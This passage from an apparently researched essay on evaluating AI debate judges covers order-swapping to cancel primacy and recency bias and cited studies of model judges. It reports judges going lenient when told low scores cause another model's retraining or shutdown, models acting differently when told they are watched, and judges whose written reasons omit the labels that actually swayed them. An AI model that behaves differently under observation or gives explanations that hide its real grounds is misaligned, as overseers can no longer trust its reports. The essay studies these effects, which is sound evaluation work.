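Averaging the two groups' credences in the example gives (0.38 + 0.62)/2 = 0.50, the correct figure for balanced arguments. This stops the order from deciding the verdict, although it doesn't make any individual judge less biased. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used this method for questions on which people disagree, with a model judging each three-round debate in both orders. A panel could do the same by giving each order to half its members, provided they voted before discussing the case.

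Averaging does not always give the right credence. Suppose A's case has a likelihood ratio of 16 and B's has a ratio of 1/4. The correct odds on A are 16 × 1/4 = 4, a credence of 0.80. A recency-prone judge who gives the earlier case half its strength arrives at:

A first: 4 × 1/4 = 1, a credence of 0.50

B first: 1/2 × 16 = 8, a credence of 0.89

The average is 0.69. Swapping the order treats the two sides equally, but it cannot make up for the judge underrating each case when it came first.

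A gap of zero does not show that the verdicts are good, either. If 80 per cent of judges choose a persuasive false answer in both orders, the gap is zero but most verdicts are wrong. The gap is also zero for a judge who ignores the debate and always picks the longer speech. Across a group of judges, it can be zero because primacy in some cancels out recency in others.

The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate* showed another fault that the gap might miss. It gave 71.7 per cent of 60 debates to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. They could see this imbalance without knowing any right answers. But if the jury preferred the opposing side regardless of speaking order, swapping the order would neither reveal nor correct that preference.

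### Telling a model judge that someone will review it

An organiser can easily add a sentence to a model judge's instructions saying that an expert will review its verdict. Tetlock attributes the effect of such accountability in people to their desire to keep the approval of those they answer to, but a model that stops running after it gives a verdict will never interact with the reviewer. The sentence can still change what the model writes, perhaps because people who expected scrutiny wrote more carefully in its training texts, but experiments would have to show this.

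Timing may also matter less for a model. Unlike Tetlock's jurors, it usually has the whole transcript available when it writes its verdict, so it can reread the speeches even if the notice of accountability comes last.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested how a model judge responds to notes suggesting a verdict, suggests that wording and timing both matter. Notes that stated a verdict as fact moved the judge substantially, especially when they were attributed to an expert in the field. Notes that named a source but stated nothing had about the same effect as filler of equal length. The notes moved verdicts most when they appeared in the judge's general instructions or in a final message, and about half as much when they appeared midway and were presented as the judge's own writing.

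This fits the advice to conceal the reviewer's views, since the model may agree with whatever opinion a notice of review hints at. A notice without such hints is less likely to bias the model, but it may have no effect. The effect of a note inserted midway is also a reason to keep interim verdicts out of a model judge's transcript.

Models respond to being told that someone is watching. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 discussions among four copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. The variety of words the models used rose by about 25 per cent over the discussion when they were told that people were monitoring them, by 22 per cent when they were told that another AI system was, and by 18 per cent when they were told that people were only an audience. However, these models were debating rather than judging, and a more varied vocabulary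 does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that a sentence about consequences could make model judges' verdicts worse. Three models labelled responses as safe or unsafe. Some judges read that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, and others that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people. The judges mostly became more lenient, even when the sentence mentioned a release, which should have made them stricter. In the most extreme of 72 comparisons, which probably overstates the usual effect, the share of subtly harmful responses that a judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent.

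The sentence described consequences for the model under evaluation, not a review of the judge, so it did not test accountability. The results do show that mentioning stakes can push verdicts in one direction without making the judge more careful. One of the three judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of that reasoning across 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

This is a problem for process accountability, which depends on the judge's explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges preferred answers labeled with a recent date or a human author, but rarely mentioned these labels in their reasons. When one answer was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown", switching the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. A reviewer who read only the explanations would miss most of this. If developers trained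 the judge on the reviewer's approval, it might learn to write more convincing explanations without changing how it reached its verdicts.

Swapping the order avoids this difficulty because it tests what the judge does, not what it writes about itself. To test accountability this way, researchers could give fresh copies of a model the same debates in both orders, with a notice of review before the transcript, the same notice after it, or a neutral sentence of equal length. If the notice works as accountability does in people, the gap between the two orders should shrink more than with the neutral sentence. Some of the questions should have known answers, because a judge that responded to the notice by giving every debater a credence of 0.5 would also show no gap.
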